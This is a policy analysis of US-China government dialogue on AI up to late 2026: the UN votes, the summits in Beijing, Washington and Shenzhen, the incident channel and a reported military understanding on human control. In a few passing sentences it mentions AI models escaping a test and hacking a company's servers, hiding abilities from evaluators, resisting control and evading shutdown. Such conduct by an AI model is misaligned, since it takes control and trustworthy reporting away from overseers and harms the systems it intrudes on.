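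China's reasons for abstaining on Mexico's resolution have to be inferred. At the committee meeting before the vote, its delegate discussed a Japanese disarmament resolution but not Mexico's. He objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and said each country should decide what to disclose. Mexico's resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control and to tell other governments, voluntarily, how they carry them out. China may have abstained because it objected to this transparency, or because it did not want to accept oversight of its whole command system. Either reason would be compatible with the narrower promise it made in Lima.

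An abstention on the resolution is weak evidence that a country opposes human control. The US, Britain and France voted against it, yet reaffirmed their own broader commitment to that principle in a joint statement. They objected in the same statement that the text did not do justice to the benefits of AI. Sullivan could not promise that the Trump administration would keep to the Lima pledge, but a year later that administration was repeating a stronger one.

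The US changed its position on the broader subject of military AI. Klare reports that it supported a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, saying that the text could lead to a global regime for "centralized control over a critical technology". China did not oppose the 2025 resolution.

In February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome document of the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, but the final text left the subject out, which RSIS attributes to the nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to accept conditions on their arsenals. Since the text had no nuclear clause, China cannot have refused to endorse it because of one. China did send a delegation, whose leader argued for "human-centered"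 military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Delegates at the summit told Reuters that tension between the US and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

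## Renewed talks under Trump, 2025 to December 2026

Neither government explained why the AI dialogue lapsed in 2025. The most likely reason is that the new administration did not want it, having shown little interest during the transition. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. US officials had planned to describe those tests in Geneva, so a new delegation would have had less to present. A tariff war then dominated relations until October, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce.

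By May 2026 the administration had changed its mind, apparently because of what new models could do to computer systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected other companies to match the leap made by Anthropic's Mythos, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest US banks to patch their vulnerabilities. Bessent also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. He said the US would write its own practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". His remarks probably did not reassure Chinese officials who, according to Sullivan, suspected a trap in American proposals.

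### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Four days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, answering a reporter's question, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing AI and improving its governance, but did not mention misuse or loss of control and gave no date for the talks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

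Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and wrote that the meeting had moved the subject into a more pragmatic framework. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would achieve much.

### AI talks within trade talks

The first AI talks under Trump took place in September, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for an eighth round of trade consultations a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called the talks the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Its spokesperson described the exchanges on trade as "candid, in-depth, and constructive", but did not describe the AI talks.

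Bessent said the US had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). By September 21 he had told CNBC that both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line", and that officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months (凤凰网, 2026, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*).

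In Geneva, White House and State Department officials had met a delegation led by a Chinese diplomat. Moving the subject to the trade talks put much more senior people in charge and gave them regular occasions to meet. It also made it harder to keep AI risk separate from trade, as US officials had tried to do in 2024. Chinese negotiators could now raise technology restrictions in the same consultations without seeming to change the subject. But they could not expect Bessent to lift the restrictions himself. When CNBC asked him in May about approvals for Nvidia's H200 chip, he said they were up to the Commerce Department.

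Under this arrangement, a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt talks on AI safety, and trade officials are not well suited to discussing how a model might deceive its evaluators.

### The White House, September 2026

On September 24, hours before he received Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence (SI), his administration's name for all AI, would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Trump had told the UN that week that the US would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. Prosecutors can charge people who misuse AI and companies that break the law, but they act after the harm and can do little about a model that nobody can stop.

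Xi said in his opening remarks that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), says he told Trump that they could continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The readout adds that "AI must be kept under human control."

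The ministry mentioned misuse and human control together but did not explain how they are related, what might escape control or what either government should do about it. The wording also varies between official English texts. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), "the two sides" should maintain human control, which makes it a joint task like preventing misuse. Summing up the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to use the AI dialogue and prevent misuse and abuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That brief report does not list human control among the points of agreement. Perhaps both presidents accepted the language on misuse, while human control was Xi's own point.

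The ministry also quoted Trump as saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. These remarks seem to conflict with his post that morning. The White House had not published its own readout by the next day, so the Chinese version was for a time the only official account.

The White House released a fact sheet late on September 25, and Xinhua published a short notice within hours. The table compares the fact sheet, as described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), with Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

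| Subject | US fact sheet | Chinese notice |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout; no mention of a new term |

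The two texts agree on substance. "By November" could have allowed an earlier meeting, but ABC News took it to mean November, so the difference in timing is probably loose drafting. The disagreement over the name is real but minor. In its account of the presidents' next meeting, Xinhua used "AI" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" for Trump's, as if the term were his alone.

### The incident channel

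*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But the two governments have not publicly said what counts as an incident. Bessent's original proposal covered threats to national security, and in November he spoke only of "serious incidents".

The definition of an incident will decide whether the channel covers misuse, loss of control or both. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack American banks, both governments would want to stop them, and Beijing would lose little by warning Washington. Warning Beijing would be harder for Washington if an American model broke out of a test and entered a Chinese company's servers. Something similar happened that summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Washington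 would have to admit that an American company had lost control of a model, and might have to reveal what the model could do. If Washington stayed silent, Chinese officials could mistake the intrusion for an American attack. A model that hid its abilities from evaluators but had not yet harmed anyone might not count as an incident.

On November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not show who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working, so in early December it seems to exist only as an agreement.

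The presidents also agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Military communications could be more useful than the AI safety channel if an AI system caused a dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the next summit, Bessent described a more technical agenda. In a New York speech he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such testing can reveal dangerous knowledge that criminals could use and signs that a model resists control. The speech was the clearest indication that year that the administration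 wanted to discuss the models themselves.

Trump and Xi met on November 19 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the "security risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The phrase "misuse and abuse" does not appear this time. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told APEC leaders the United States opposed global regulation of AI. He also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

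Trump's remarks are less contradictory than they sound. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that the US was committed to dialogue on superintelligence but would not let it "drift toward global governance". That position leaves room for an arrangement between two governments, but not for a treaty or a UN body. Trump did not say which guardrails he meant.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there. But neither Xinhua's account of their meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions separate talks between officials. The two governments may have postponed the exchange, held it without announcing it, or treated the summit as the exchange.

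The same day, Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In the last, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no timetable for it, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration's goals were not ambitious.

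The declaration does not mention AI. At the meeting, Putin offered to cooperate on AI governance and Xi called for crisis communication to reduce misjudgments, according to *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026). A sentence in the declaration on human control of the use of nuclear weapons would have extended the Lima pledge to Russia, but it is not known whether anyone proposed one. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still take up the subject.

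### Bessent's account of a military understanding

On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had gone beyond the Lima statement by agreeing that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He considered this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

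The understanding would apply to conventional as well as nuclear weapons, but Bessent gave two versions of it, one for "any" military decision and one for "major" actions. Selecting and attacking a single vehicle with a drone is a military decision, but few officers would call it a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. An officer who launches a thousand drones is involved in what follows even if the drones choose all the targets.

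No Chinese text appears to confirm Bessent's account. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but nothing on military use. In Lima, by contrast, both sides' accounts contained the pledge. Beijing would have had little difficulty accepting the principle, since it called for human control of weapons systems in its 2025 white paper. Bessent may have been reporting a real exchange that Chinese officials left out of their summary, or he may have applied Xi's general remark to military decisions.

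Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent is the treasury secretary and does not command any forces. His interview is the main evidence for the commitment until a defense ministry repeats it or it appears in a joint text.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expects them to discuss trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. The US has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a group agreement on it is unlikely. The two presidents could still clarify the incident channel or the military understanding.

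### Why Xi calls for human control

Commentators have offered three explanations for Xi's wording: he is worried about advanced AI, he wants China to lead in governing it, or he wants the US to ease its chip controls.

Some of the analysts who spoke to ABC News thought that AI out of human control would threaten both countries, which would give Xi a reason to be sincere. The danger was also less hypothetical than it had been during the Geneva talks. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they were slowing development for safety reasons. Framework 3.0, which included cases of models evading shutdown, was published ten days before the White House summit. Xi used much the same phrase in Shanghai in July, in Washington and in Shenzhen, so he did not come up with it for Trump, though repeating it does not prove that he meant it. His concern may also be partly about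 American models, which his state security minister had described as a danger to China's infrastructure.

Roytburg emphasizes China's bid to lead on AI governance. She points out that Xi's words in Washington closely matched those of speakers at the UN Security Council a day earlier, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that they let Beijing look responsible while Trump rejected new rules. In July China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Its launch is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead. The similarity to the Security Council speeches is weaker evidence, because Xi had already used the phrase in July. Xi could want to lead on AI governance and also be worried about AI.

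Roytburg's report that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September supports the case for leverage. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organization, warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Xi's remark that the two countries should "not guard against each other" on AI also supports this case, and the Chinese delegates in Geneva had quickly turned from AI risk to export controls.

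If Xi was offering cooperation on safety in return for chips, he had received little by November. On the Monday before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Xi still called for coordination on AI risk three days after the new restrictions, without making it conditional on lifting them. He may have been keeping the offer open for later. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were still allowed to buy because China was building its own supply. If so, access to American chips may be worth less to Beijing than it was at the time of the Geneva talks, although Bessent had reason to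 play down the controls' effect.
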